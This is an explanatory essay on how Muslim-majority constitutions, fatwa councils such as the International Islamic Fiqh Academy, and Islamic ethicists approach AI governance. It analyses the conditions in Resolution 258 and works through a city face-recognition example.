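# How Muslim-majority states and Islamic scholarship shape national AI governance

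## Who issues rules on AI in the Muslim world, and whom they bind

Some fifty countries have a Muslim majority, and many of their governments now write strategies, guidelines and laws on artificial intelligence. Islamic jurists also publish religious rulings on whether and how Muslims may build and use it. A company may be fined for breaking an AI statute, but courts usually can't penalize it for ignoring a religious ruling.

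Muslim-majority states give Islam different roles in law. The constitutions of Saudi Arabia and Turkey, for example, give it almost opposite ones. A country's AI rules therefore can't be assumed to be Islamic because most of its people are Muslim. Whether they are depends on the text of each rule and who drafted it.

AI rules can cover everyday matters, such as personal data and faked images, as well as frontier risk, which is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems. People could misuse these systems, for example by using a model to help shut down a power grid. Humans could also lose control of a system, so that its operators can no longer correct it or switch it off.

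### How jurists reach a ruling

Sharia is the moral and legal path that Muslims believe God has set. They know it through the Quran and the Sunnah, the Prophet Muhammad's example. Fiqh is jurists' human understanding of that path, and it varies by school of law and can change. Scripture does not mention machine learning, so Muslim scholars' conclusions about it are fiqh, and competent jurists may disagree.

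A fatwa is an answer from a qualified jurist or council to a question of Islamic law. Believers may follow it as a matter of conscience, but it has no legal force unless a state gives it some.

Where scripture does not settle a question, jurists often reason from the aims of Islamic law (maqasid al-sharia), classically the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Many scholars add honour. Jurists may also ground a ruling in public benefit (maslaha). Both ideas are broad, and almost any sensible regulation protects life or property, so it is hard to show that a given rule came from Islamic reasoning.

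Few jurists know enough engineering or medicine to rule alone on modern questions. Councils therefore practise collective ijtihad, fresh legal reasoning by a group of jurists, usually with advice from technical experts. For example, many modern abattoirs stun animals before slaughter, and there is a dispute about whether this makes the meat unlawful, because the Quran forbids Muslims to eat an animal that was already dead before slaughter. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy (2025), a council of jurists from across the Muslim world, considered the question in Doha in May 2025, after its secretariat had held symposia with medical specialists. The scholars divided stunning methods by their effect on the animal. They ruled out any method that kills the animal before slaughter, and accepted that methods which only dull pain may be lawful.

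The jurists kept the old rule. They lacked a fact about electricity and animal bodies, which the specialists could supply. Participants had no such specific rule for electronic games, which the Doha session also discussed, so they relied on general maxims, including that beneficial things are lawful by default and harmful things unlawful. A jurist considering an AI system can likewise look for an existing rule that covers what the system does or weigh its benefits against its harms.

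### The councils that work across borders

The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC) is an intergovernmental body of 57 member states. Its council of jurists is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy (IIFA), based in Jeddah. Hissein Brahim Taha, the OIC's Secretary General, calls the academy the organisation's "religious wing" in his foreword to the *IIFA Resolutions Ebook 2024* (2024). A separate body, the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), has 53 member states and does roughly the work that UNESCO does for the United Nations. ICESCO issued the Riyadh Charter on AI in 2025, and the IIFA's jurists reviewed it before adopting *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

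OIC foreign ministers adopted the current statute of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Niamey, Niger, in 2020. Each member state nominates one jurist to the academy's council. Jurists from Muslim communities elsewhere and from Islamic organisations may fill up to a third of the seats, and the council must represent the different schools of law. Outside experts can attend and join the debate, but only members vote, and they decide by simple majority. More than 230 scholars and experts attended the academy's meeting in Doha, bringing 187 research papers between them.

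The academy's independence from governments is debatable. Its statute provides for "full independence from OIC Member States", but those states nominate most of its members and pay into its budget, and the OIC's Secretary General appoints the head of its secretariat. These ties don't prove that governments steer the academy's rulings, but they do give governments influence over which jurists make them.

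The statute does not oblige states to follow the academy's resolutions. The academy can draft model laws for states to consult when they amend their own, but this is the closest it comes to lawmaking. During the Doha discussion of Islamic finance, participants said that the academy's resolutions should be binding references across that industry, which suggests that banks did not already have to comply with them.

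### Four kinds of text

Governments and councils issue four kinds of texts on AI, and a text's title does not reliably indicate how binding it is.

| Text | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or decree | A parliament, king or president | Everyone it covers, companies included | Whatever penalty the law provides, such as a fine, prosecution or loss of a licence |
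| National guideline | A ministry or AI agency | Nobody, as a matter of law | No penalty, unless a law or contract makes compliance a condition |
| Intergovernmental charter | An organisation of states | Governments that endorse it, politically but not legally | Criticism from other governments at most |
| Fatwa | A jurist or council | Believers who accept the issuer's authority, in conscience | Nothing in court, unless state law gives the fatwa force |

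Calling a text a "charter" or "declaration" does not make it enforceable. Cismas (2011), in a paper on the OIC's human rights commission, classes one human rights declaration as a non-binding legal instrument. Treaties, by contrast, bind states that accept them through formal procedures. In Iran parliament must approve a treaty, and in Saudi Arabia the king issues it by royal decree. An AI charter that goes through no such procedure does not change the legal duties of companies or citizens.

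Officials may also copy a sentence from a fatwa into a guideline, and a parliament may later enact the guideline as law, perhaps without mentioning the fatwa. Researchers therefore need to investigate how binding a text is separately from where its ideas came from.

### Five constitutions

Saudi Arabia's *Basic Law of Governance* (1992) makes the Quran and the Sunnah the country's constitution (Article 1) and places all state laws under them (Article 7). The courts apply sharia and any state laws that do not conflict with scripture (Article 48). Article 45 provides for a Board of Senior Ulema, the kingdom's leading council of religious scholars, and a government department of religious research and fatwas. Under the revised text in Constitute's online archive, *Saudi Arabia 1992 (rev. 2013)* (1992), the king also picks the 150 members of the Shura Council, a consultative assembly, from scholars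 and specialists. But laws take effect by royal decree, and no article of the Basic Law gives the Board of Senior Ulema a vote on them. The courts could apply an AI law copied from a European model as long as it did not contradict scripture.

In Iran, clerics can block legislation. Article 4 of the *Constitution* requires all laws and regulations to rest on Islamic criteria, and parliament must send everything it passes to the Guardian Council, which has ten days to review it and can ask for ten more. Six of the council's twelve members are clerics whom the country's Leader selects; the other six are lawyers whom parliament elects from the judiciary chief's nominees. All twelve vote on whether a law fits the constitution, but only the clerics vote on whether it fits Islam, so four clerics are enough to send an AI bill back to parliament. This gives them strong power to reject bills, but their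 approval is evidence only that they saw no conflict with Islam, not that they shaped the text.

Turkey is at the other extreme. Article 2 of its constitution (Constitute's English text, *Turkey 1982 (rev. 2017)*, 1982) defines the republic as secular, and Article 4 forbids anyone even to propose changing that. Article 24 bars using religion to base the legal order even partly on religious tenets. Turkey nevertheless keeps its official religious authority, the Presidency of Religious Affairs, inside the state administration, where Article 136 requires it to work in accordance with secularism. The government can ask this authority for its views on AI but cannot cite a religious ruling as the ground for a statute.

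Article 29 of Indonesia's 1945 constitution bases the state on belief in the one God and guarantees freedom of worship, but does not make Islam the official religion. The Indonesian Ulema Council, the country's best-known fatwa body, is not part of the government, and its fatwas are not laws in themselves.

Islam is Malaysia's official religion, but the constitution is the supreme law of the federation under Article 4 (Constitute, *Malaysia 1957 (rev. 2007)*, 1957). How far a Malaysian fatwa could apply to AI depends on how the constitution divides lawmaking between a federal list and a state list, which Malay Mail (2025) describes in its report on a recent court case. Islamic law is on the state list, and the states may apply it only to "persons professing the religion of Islam". Communications regulation is a federal matter.

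### When a fatwa becomes law

Malaysian states offer the clearest example of fatwas with legal force. Once a state publishes its fatwa committee's ruling in the official gazette, the ruling binds Muslims in that state. On 19 June 2025, the Federal Court of Malaysia clarified the limits of this power in *SIS Forum (M) & Anor v Jawatankuasa Fatwa Negeri Selangor & Ors* (2025). The case concerned a 2014 fatwa in which Selangor's fatwa committee declared Sisters in Islam, a women's rights group that operates through a company called SIS Forum, deviant for its liberalism and religious pluralism. The committee also allowed the seizure of publications with such views and told the federal communications regulator to act against them on social media.

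The majority, led by Chief Justice Tengku Maimun, rejected the argument that the fatwa was a mere suggestion. Under Selangor's legislation, a gazetted fatwa binds every Muslim in the state, the sharia courts must recognise it, and disobeying it is an offence. But the judges reasoned that the fatwa could not bind a company, because a company cannot pray, fast or go on pilgrimage and so cannot profess a faith. The legal scholar See (2025) notes in *Malaysian Federal Court Held that a Fatwa Cannot Declare a Company 'Deviant'* that a company does not become a believer even by paying zakat, the Islamic alms tax, on behalf of its Muslim members. The court therefore confined the declaration of deviance to individuals. It also struck out the paragraphs on seizures and on the regulator, since a state committee has no authority over federal powers. It left the religious authorities to decide whether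 the group's beliefs were deviant.

One of the four judges, Abu Bakar Jais, dissented. He argued that a company cannot exist without people to run it, and that since all of this company's directors were Muslims, the majority had let them avoid a fatwa by acting through a company. He would have left the whole dispute to the sharia courts. The majority's view is the law, but his would matter a good deal for AI if courts adopted it, because companies build and run nearly all the important AI systems.

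Suppose a Malaysian state gazetted a fatwa against a certain chatbot. A Muslim resident who kept using it could be brought before a sharia court. The company that makes it could not, non-Muslims could keep using it, and the fatwa committee could not order the federal regulator to block it. The court's decision changed little for individual Muslims. Four days later, Selangor's mufti, Anhar Opir, said in Bernama's *Fatwa Against Liberalism Remains Valid For Muslims* (2025) that the fatwa against liberalism still bound them.

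### Three tests of influence

Outside such cases, Islamic scholarship can affect AI rules only if the people who write the rules take it up. Three questions, put to each state rule in turn, help to establish whether they did:

- Does the rule cite Islamic sources?
- Did religious scholars help draft it?
- Does it contain anything that its secular models lack?

The list excludes shared vocabulary because words such as "justice" appear in both religious and secular law. Article 8 of the Saudi Basic Law bases government on justice, consultation and equality in accordance with sharia. Article 2 of the Turkish constitution also uses "justice", in the sentence that makes the republic secular. If an AI guideline from either country listed justice among its principles, a reader could not tell from the word alone whether the drafters had the Quran in mind or an ethics template from abroad.

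All three questions have weaknesses. An official can add a verse to a finished draft without changing any duty in it, and scholars may sit on a drafting committee but lose every argument there. A clause with no counterpart in the foreign model is better evidence, because somebody must have had a reason to write it, but that reason may be political. A government that dislikes criticism can restrict AI-made satire without jurists' involvement. Comparing the text with the foreign model can also miss real influence, because Islamic and secular reasoning often lead drafters to the same rule.

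The most convincing example of an Islamic rule would be a clause that appears in no secular model, cites an Islamic source, and belongs to a text that religious scholars helped write. If a rule meets none of these three tests, there is no basis for calling it Islamic, whatever its drafters privately believed.

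## The ruling that AI is permitted, and its conditions

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's Resolution No. 258 is the closest thing the Muslim world has to a common ruling on AI. The academy's council adopted the resolution, which is about a page long, in Doha in May 2025. The council had 33 research papers on AI to review (ICESCO, 2025). ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, has been a member of the academy since 2020 and was announced as rapporteur for the AI session, so ICESCO, the organisation behind the Riyadh Charter, was well placed to influence the jurists' discussion.

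The resolution describes AI as programs and machines that simulate human intelligence, with many benefits and some potential harms. It makes developing and using AI permissible by default, on six conditions:

1. The system's purpose, use, funding and outcomes are lawful.
2. It brings benefit and prevents harm.
3. It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It protects information and preserves public and private rights and freedoms.
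5. It does not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. People use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

The council also recommended a study of whether AI could have legal personality, the standing that lets companies hold rights and duties. It recommended specialised symposia on AI and its ethics as well.

### Who has to prove what

Jurists generally treat a new thing as permissible until someone produces evidence against it. Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar Al-Ifta, applies this principle to AI in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*. It supports this with a Quranic verse in which God puts everything in the heavens and on earth at humanity's service, and a saying of the Prophet that whatever God has not mentioned is pardoned. People can therefore build chatbots without first finding a text that allows them, and anyone who wants to ban them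 must show what is wrong with them.

Jurists must still look for evidence. In Resolution No. 257, printed in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2025), the same council set terms for istishab, the presumption that an existing ruling continues until evidence requires a change. A jurist who relies on it must first have searched thoroughly and be reasonably certain that no contrary evidence exists, and he must respect the aims of Islamic law. This standard is demanding for AI because each new model brings new evidence, while a permission from May 2025 rests on what the jurists could know then.

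Islamic law does not presume everything permissible. Many jurists treat meat as unlawful until they know that the slaughter was valid, which may help explain why the council handled two questions differently at its Doha session. It postponed its ruling on stunning birds until researchers could verify current methods, so the distinctions participants drew in discussion did not become a ruling. It permitted AI without waiting for research, although nobody at the session could have known what AI systems would be able to do a few years later.

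A regulator who follows the precautionary principle would require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. The academy's six conditions could have a similar effect, but their wording does not settle who must prove that they have been met. The developer must do so if the permission begins only once all six are met, but if the permission already exists and a breach would end it, a critic must show the breach.

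Dar Al-Ifta's account fits the second reading better. *The use of artificial intelligence in the creation of electronic Mushafs*, a fatwa on digital copies of the Quran, treats new things as presumptively permissible unless there is a reason to prohibit them, such as harm to others or a lack of legal safeguards. Yet it puts the burden on developers who use AI to produce Quran copies and recitations. The responsible authorities must first review and approve their programs, because strict rules govern how the Quran is recited.

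This is in effect a licensing rule, and Dar Al-Ifta saw no conflict between it and the presumption of permissibility. Jurists could argue in the same way that any AI system that might help someone kill large numbers of people should need official approval, since protecting life is one of the classical aims of Islamic law. Dar Al-Ifta does not extend its requirement that far, and Resolution 258 does not require prior approval for anything.

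### The conditions in hard cases

It is hard to say whether a general-purpose model has a lawful purpose, because the model behind a chatbot may translate a hospital leaflet for one user and write a fraudulent email for the next. The condition covers outcomes as well as purposes, so on a strict reading the first successful fraud would make the whole model unlawful. No general-purpose model could pass that test, so the permission would be almost useless.

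The alternative is to judge each use separately. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta applies the maxim that a means takes the same ruling as its end, so using AI can be anything from obligatory to prohibited, depending on the purpose. The researchers at Doha broadly agreed, according to *مؤتمر مجمع الفقه الإسلامي بالدوحة.. الذكاء الاصطناعي وحماية الطفولة على طاولة العلماء*, IslamOnline's Arabic report on the session. This approach works well for users, but it gives developers few duties to prevent foreseeable misuse.

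The existing doctrine of "blocking the means" (sadd al-dhara'i) could fill this gap. It lets jurists forbid a permitted act because it leads to a forbidden result. Classical jurists debated, for example, whether a farmer may sell grapes to a customer who will make wine from them. For an AI developer, the equivalent questions would be how likely a misuse is, whether the developer knows about it and how hard it would be to prevent. The council did not use the doctrine in Resolution 258, so developers cannot learn from the text how much they must do to prevent misuse.

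The requirement of lawful funding is more distinctively Islamic, since secular AI guidelines rarely cover how a developer raises its money. IslamOnline reported that papers at the same session treated any increase stipulated in a loan contract as forbidden interest. A company that built its data centre with an interest-bearing bank loan would therefore seem to breach the condition. The resolution does not specify whether the loan would also make it unlawful for a hospital to use that company's software to detect cancer.

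The condition on benefit and harm must allow some harm, because the council's opening clause acknowledged that AI has potential harms. The academy's president, Saleh bin Humaid, told the session that it would study AI by weighing benefits, harms and consequences. Jurists could cite the condition both for and against a screening tool that finds more tumours overall but misses more of them in dark-skinned patients. One might allow the tool because it saves lives on balance. Another might start from the maxim that harm may be neither inflicted nor returned, and forbid it until the developer fixes the fault. Read literally, the condition is also stricter than the usual presumption, under which a harmless amusement needs no benefit to be lawful.

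The ban on insulting religion protects all religions, not only Islam. Indonesia's Ulema Council raised a similar objection to an AI-made video of hell (Salsabila, *Indonesia’s Ulema Council Condemns Controversial AI-Generated Content Depicting Hell*).

The conditions on rights and security can conflict over face recognition. The same cameras could help officials find a lost child in a crowd of pilgrims and help police identify everyone at a protest. The council did not define "rights and freedoms" or rank them against security, so a government could cite the security condition to defend the surveillance, and its critics could cite the rights condition to oppose it.

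The resolution also does not name anyone to judge what threatens "national security". Jurists have no access to intelligence, so in practice the government will usually decide. Some governments would count an encrypted messaging tool or a chatbot that helps strikers organise as a threat. The OIC's member states also have different enemies, so a hacking tool that protects one may threaten another, and both could cite this condition in their favour.

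The condition on security can restrain a state only if somebody outside the government is free to apply it, and the United Arab Emirates has come close to ruling that out by statute. Its law on the UAE Council for Fatwa (UAE, 2024) bars religious bodies and licensed muftis from issuing fatwas on matters that existing laws or resolutions regulate. It also reserves to the council any fatwa on contemporary issues that affect the country's political, economic or social stability. An independent mufti who publicly ruled that a government AI system endangered society would risk a fine.

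Honesty and transparency seem easier to apply, and a company that passed off a faked recording as real would plainly violate them. A bank that uses a neural network to assess loan applications is a harder case. It can tell applicants about the system and document how its engineers built it, but it may be unable to explain why the system turned a particular person down. The condition concerns transparency in AI's "use", which suggests that disclosure would suffice, though a rejected applicant would have good reason to want an explanation.

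### What the council left out

The resolution does not mention human oversight, autonomous systems or catastrophic harm. No condition requires that a person be able to correct a system or switch it off. The conditions on harm and security would cover a model that helped someone shut down a power grid, but they set no threshold of danger, require no testing and do not specify when a developer must stop.

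The jurists had discussed some of these subjects. The research papers dealt with whether autonomous machines have legal capacity, who pays for the damage they cause and whether software agents may conclude contracts. Most researchers who considered robots in complete human or animal form would forbid making them, while one would allow it. The resolution contains none of this. Disagreement may explain some of the omissions, but the researchers agreed that a machine may not serve as a judge, and the council left that out too. IslamOnline's long summary of the papers mentions no discussion of humans losing control of AI or of AI causing mass deaths.

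The council was more specific about electronic games than about AI. Resolution No. 260, also reproduced by the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, made games permissible by default but named the interests they must not harm, which match the five classical aims of Islamic law. It also ruled out games that lead people to neglect their religious or worldly duties. The council recommended monitoring tools, closer supervision of children by age group, and legislation to reduce the risks. For AI it recommended only a study and some symposia, so a government seeking religious support for a law would find more in the resolution on games.

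### Rulings from other authorities

Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta takes the position closest to the academy's. Both make AI permissible by default and let its purpose and effects change the ruling, but only Dar Al-Ifta cites scriptural grounds. Egypt's Grand Mufti, ‘Ayyad, makes the same case for a general audience in *Resolving Family Issues*. Asked to imagine whether the Prophet would use AI, he answers that the Prophet taught Muslims to use the means available to them for human well-being rather than reject them.

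Dar Al-Ifta permits AI in general but firmly prohibits some specific uses. It forbids Muslims to rely on AI for fatwas. Middle East AI News' *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* reports that it has also ruled against relying solely on AI to interpret the Quran. Scholars of Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Indonesian Muslim organisation, reached a similar position. According to ANTARA, they allow people to ask AI religious questions but forbid them to act on the answers.

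These firm rulings all concern religious knowledge. Jurists know that field best, can spot an AI system's mistakes in it themselves, and have their own authority in it to protect. They would depend on outside experts to judge credit scoring or military software, and have offered general principles on these rather than firm rulings.

Other leading authorities have spoken about AI, but no general ruling from them has turned up. In an October 2025 speech at a seminar held with the World Economic Forum, Sheikh Abdallah Bin Bayyah, who chairs the UAE Council for Fatwa, called for a global ethical framework to keep AI from becoming "intelligence without conscience" (Sumaira FH, 2025, *Bin Bayyah Calls For Establishment Of Global Ethical Framework For AI*). The speech is not binding, though a public fatwa from his council would bind companies and government bodies in the UAE.

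Indonesia's Ulema Council has likewise issued warnings and encouragement. In July 2026 it cautioned Muslims against learning religion from AI without a teacher, according to *MUI Canangkan Jihad Digital* (2026). Its chairman, Anwar Iskandar, urged Islamic organisations in November to adapt their preaching to the AI era, according to Winarno's *Ketua MUI Dorong Ormas Islam Lakukan Transformasi Dakwah di Era Digital* (2026). Neither statement addresses whether an Indonesian company may build a particular system.

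Malaysia's minister for religious affairs, Mohd Na'im Mokhtar, has asked Islamic authorities to write guidelines on AI, citing deepfakes and distorted religious content, according to *Religious authorities urged to develop Shariah guidelines for AI use*. A national committee could advise on AI but could not settle the question. In a 2024 case about the company GISB Holdings, the minister explained that the committee would give only a legal opinion and that each state would decide on its own fatwa, according to The Star's *MKI committee to provide legal view on GISB* (2024). Individual scholars have already offered personal guidance. In Siakap Keli's *Punyai Potensi Besar Dalam Ekonomi, Dr Zul Syor 3 Saranan Mengenai AI*, one known as Dr Zul applies the usual presumption of permissibility to AI.

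No general ruling on AI has turned up from al-Azhar, Egypt's historic centre of Sunni learning, from Turkey's Presidency of Religious Affairs, or from the senior Shia jurists of Najaf in Iraq and Qom in Iran. They may have addressed AI in replies to individual believers, which are easy to miss. It is therefore unclear whether they agree with the academy.

### Should one council rule on AI?

*The Islamic world should establish a Fatwa Council for AI* (2025), an opinion article in The National, proposes a council of scholars, technologists and ethicists. The council would consider questions such as whether AI may lead prayers where there is no imam, and what would make a dating app's algorithm halal, or religiously lawful. It would also certify AI products, train scholars and help to build Arabic datasets. The article argues that Muslims will otherwise have to live with the values that foreign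 developers have built into AI systems, and that the Gulf states have the money and computing power to lead.

Some religious officials want closer coordination too. In August 2025, a conference of fatwa authorities in Cairo described official fatwa institutions as a "fortified shield" against mistaken rulings and urged them to unify their efforts and to research emerging technologies and cyber warfare in advance, according to *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025), published by Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta. At the same conference, Bin Bayyah's delegation stressed the need for global efforts towards institutional ijtihad, GDN Online reported.

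The case for a new council is weaker than its supporters suggest. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy already brings jurists and outside experts together, and it had ruled on AI two months before the article appeared. In another Doha resolution, on Islamic finance, it declared its decisions a "supreme" sharia reference for OIC member states. The article does not mention the academy or explain who would appoint the new council's members. Gulf governments are also major investors in AI, so if they paid for the council, its jurists would be certifying their sponsors' products.

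Central authority would also make mistakes harder to correct. The UAE's law is an extreme example. It bans questioning the fatwa council's public rulings in the media or online. Fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 dirhams and double for repeat offenders. People may ask the council to reconsider, but only through a procedure the council sets. An AI ruling based on a wrong technical assumption could survive for years under such a system, because engineers who spotted the error could not safely criticise the ruling in public.

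There is also a religious argument for leaving rulings to many bodies. In an interview with Mingguan Malaysia (2025), reproduced on the website of the Federal Territories' mufti, the interviewee was asked about the confusion when fatwas differ between Malaysian states. He replied that a national council can coordinate views, but that disagreement enriches them and shows freedom of thought. Shia believers usually follow a senior jurist of their own choosing, so they would have little reason to accept the verdict of a council in the Gulf.

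Sharing evidence would be more practical for fatwa councils than sharing authority. The UAE Council for Fatwa launched a charter in 2023 that encourages fatwa bodies to exchange expertise on scientific developments (Gulf Today, *UAE Council for Fatwa launches Abu Dhabi Charter for Scientific Developments*, 2023). Jurists need this help with AI. Dr Zul begins his guidance with the maxim that a ruling on a thing depends on a full picture of it, but few fatwa offices can test an AI model themselves. Councils in Cairo and Kuala Lumpur could use the same test results and still reach different rulings.

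## What Islamic ethicists argue about AI

The academy's resolution permits AI that brings benefit and prevents harm, but it does not explain how to weigh one against the other. Academic ethicists have worked more on that question. Their conclusions are not binding, but they usually explain their reasoning at greater length than fatwa councils do.

Islamic ethicists often judge AI by the aims of Islamic law, by public benefit, by its effect on people's character, or by what humans owe God as trustees. Many papers combine several of these approaches.

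Suppose a city wants to add live face recognition to its street cameras. Police would load two watch lists, one of missing children and one of crime suspects. The software turns each passing face into a string of numbers, compares it with the photographs on the lists, and alerts an officer when the similarity score passes a threshold. A low threshold finds more of the people on the lists but also flags more strangers. If the cameras scan a million faces a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000, officers receive 100 false alerts. If five people on the lists walk past and the software recognises four, only four of that day's 104 alerts are correct.

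### The protected aims

Evaluation by maqasid starts from the premise that God gave the law for people's good, in this life and the next. Any interest that the law protects can be at stake to different degrees. Helmy (2021), in *From Islamic Modernism to Theorizing Authoritarianism*, credits the eleventh-century jurist al-Juwayni with the three degrees that later jurists adopted: necessities, needs and luxuries, which many writers call improvements. Necessities outweigh needs, which outweigh improvements. Ethicists have applied the scheme to many uses of AI, including Islamic finance (Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Finance*, 2026) and faked images (*Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse*, 2025).

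For the city's cameras, a first pass might look like this:

| Interest | What the cameras could protect | What they could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Worshippers at a mosque that someone has threatened | The freedom to attend a mosque that the government dislikes |
| Life | An abducted child | A bystander whom armed officers mistake for a suspect |
| Intellect | Very little | Open discussion, if people avoid meetings for fear of identification |
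| Lineage | A lost child's return to its parents | The privacy of family life |
| Property | Goods that thieves would take | Public money, if the system fails |
| Honour | Very little | The reputation of people whom officers stop by mistake, and everyone's privacy |

A jurist can settle the easy conflicts by comparing how much is at stake on each side. He would refuse a shop that wanted the camera feed so it could greet regular customers by name, because the small improvement in business wouldn't justify the loss of their privacy. He would allow a few hours of scanning to find a child abducted an hour ago, because a life is at stake and the scanning does far less harm to passers-by.

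*Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) sets out the "jurisprudence of balancing" (fiqh al-muwazanat) for harder conflicts. Issues that affect whole communities take precedence over those that affect individuals, definite harms over speculative benefits, and preventing harm over securing benefit. Scholars must also consider later consequences and whether an alternative exists, and they may not use balancing to override a clear prohibition. The paper uses face recognition as an example of a choice between two harms. Police say the technology finds missing children and prevents terrorism, while China has used it to persecute Uyghurs. AbuTaleb and colleagues leave the verdict to other scholars.

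Two careful scholars could apply these rules to the missing children and reach opposite results. One permits the search because the child's life is a necessity and death is irreversible, whereas the intrusion is slight if the software immediately deletes every face that does not match. This scholar regards abuse by some future government as only a possibility.

One argument against using live facial recognition to find missing children is that police already search with patrols, witnesses and public appeals. The technology would mostly make the search faster, which counts as an improvement rather than a necessity. The cameras would also scan everyone in the city every day for the sake of a few families. Governments have abused such systems before, so the doctrine of blocking the means gives a jurist grounds to forbid this one.

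The city could test the factual part of this dispute by running a trial and counting how many children the cameras find that patrols would have missed, and how often officials misuse the footage. But a trial cannot settle how to apply the maxim that preventing harm comes first. The maxim supports the second scholar's position only if finding a child counts as securing a benefit. The first scholar can describe it as preventing a death, in which case the maxim supports using the cameras. A jurist cannot use the five aims to choose between these descriptions.

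AbuTaleb and colleagues would forbid AI to issue fatwas on its own, because they class easier access to religious rulings as an improvement but mistaken guidance as a threat to religion itself. Yet they acknowledge that many Muslims in non-Muslim countries have no scholar to ask. For those people, access looks more like a need, which brings its benefit much closer in weight to the risk of mistaken guidance.

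The list of suspects is harder to defend than the list of children. Catching a suspect may save a life or only prevent a bicycle theft, and most alerts will point to innocent people. *Digital Surveillance and Human Dignity (Ḥifẓ al-ʿIrḍ)* (Assayouti and Ogunwolu, 2026), which draws on Nigeria's experience, argues that Islam allows surveillance only within strict limits, to prevent unjustified intrusion and damage to reputations. *AI-Enhanced Criminal Investigations and Ḥudūd Offenses* (Jibril, Bello and Abubakar, 2025) compares face recognition and predictive policing with the Quran's requirements for evidence and confession, and finds a fundamental tension.

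*AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) proposes a doctrine of "computational bayyina", or machine evidence, which would set out when a probabilistic output is sufficient, how much weight it carries and what precautions must accompany it. Applied to policing, such a doctrine might allow an officer to ask someone's name after an alert but not to make an arrest. A jurist could also approve the children's list and reject the suspects' list, even though both use the same cameras.

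Secular lists of AI principles usually place privacy, fairness and safety side by side. Under the maqasid method, the city's supplier would also have to state which interest its product protects and whether people need that protection or would merely like it. A regulator would refuse a product that endangers a necessity to provide an improvement, however fair and transparent the product was. AbuTaleb and colleagues also want scholars and engineers to derive design rules from the aims in steps. The aim of protecting honour might lead to the objective that nobody can reconstruct an innocent person's movements, and then to a rule that the software deletes non-matching faces at once. Human-rights courts consider comparable questions about necessity and proportionality, so the method adds more to a list of principles than to secular law as a whole.

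### Public benefit, with more than one valid answer

Elmahjub (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, treats disagreement over how to judge AI as legitimate. He defines public benefit (maslaha) as an ethical state of affairs in harmony with God's will, which jurists identify from scripture and other sources. They have measured this benefit either by welfare or utility, or by duty. Since Islamic jurisprudence supports both approaches, neither can be the only Islamic standard for AI. A government can use Islamic jurisprudence to defend AI infrastructure as maximising utility, and critics can use it to reject utility as the sole measure of value.

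A jurist who measures welfare would choose the alert threshold with the best overall result, counting children found, crimes solved, innocent people stopped and money spent. A jurist who reasons from duty would ask what the city owes each person who walks past. The Quran tells believers not to spy on one another (49:12), and Alqodsi and Bidin, in *Privacy and Confidentiality in Islam*, look to the Quran and the Sunnah for the protection of personal matters. If scanning innocent people is spying, finding a few more children does not justify it. But the city may also have a duty to rescue a child, so reasoning from duty does not always lead to a ban.

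On Elmahjub's view, a regulator should disclose which understanding of benefit it has used, and a developer cannot sell a single "Islamic" setting. Secular lists of principles rarely include either requirement. The same problem arises in language models. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal et al., 2026), a set of 10,013 multiple-choice questions on Islamic knowledge, includes a task that detects whether a model favours one school of law.

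Pluralism works better for a chatbot, which can present several rulings, than for a city, which must decide whether to turn the cameras on. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients*, a paper on Saudi medical ethics, partly attributes contradictory rulings on new medical questions to Islam's lack of a supreme religious authority. Elmahjub explains why both scholars may be reasoning correctly, but the city still needs someone with the authority to decide.

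### Character

Virtue ethicists doubt that rules are enough. People who only want to satisfy a regulator will find gaps in any rulebook, and a system that complies with every rule can still make its users lazy or suspicious. These ethicists ask what a technology does to the people who build and use it, and whether anyone should build it at all. They take their idea of good character from revelation, so a developer cannot define virtue as whatever customers prefer.

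*Exploring The Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from An Islamic Ethical Perspective* (Kannike and Fahm, 2025) includes ihsan, or moral excellence, among the principles that should guide AI. In *What Makes Work "Good" in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Ghaly (2023) argues that AI in the workplace is disturbing the norms by which communities recognise good work, and that Muslims, like everyone else, must re-examine theirs.

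*An Overview of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Issues* (Mustapha, Kamaruddin and Haron, 2025), from Universiti Malaya and the International Islamic University Malaysia, makes a more practical proposal. It draws on a student survey to set out a guideline against using AI to plagiarise, called TAQIT after the Arabic words for verification, good character, intellect, integrity and God-consciousness.

The habit of verification would matter most for the city's police. An officer who has it treats an alert as an unconfirmed report and checks the photograph before approaching anyone. A regulator could test for the habit by sending officers false alerts and counting how many they catch. It could also check whether patrols that rely on the cameras stop noticing lost children. Secular guidelines often require human oversight, but a virtue ethicist would also ask how years of this work affect the person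 doing it.

Inspectors cannot measure God-consciousness, however, and a company can hold an ethics course without changing its product. AbuTaleb and colleagues therefore treat engineers' character as a supplement to firm rulings and legal liability.

### Trusteeship

The trusteeship argument starts from the belief that the world belongs to God, who has given humans the earth and their own powers in trust (khilafa, amana) and will ask how they used them. The Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane has built a moral philosophy on this idea, and Hashas and al-Khatib edited a volume about it, *Islamic Ethics and the Trusteeship Paradigm*. Razzaq and Razzaq argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility* that people should judge AI morally rather than merely regulate or celebrate it. Trusteeship gives a reason to do so, because people can betray God's trust even with a legal product.

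AbuTaleb and colleagues cite the Prophet's saying that everyone is a shepherd responsible for a flock, and apply it to developers and executives, whose flock includes people who never signed a contract with them. They criticise Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post, arguing that legal immunity does not make a company innocent before God.

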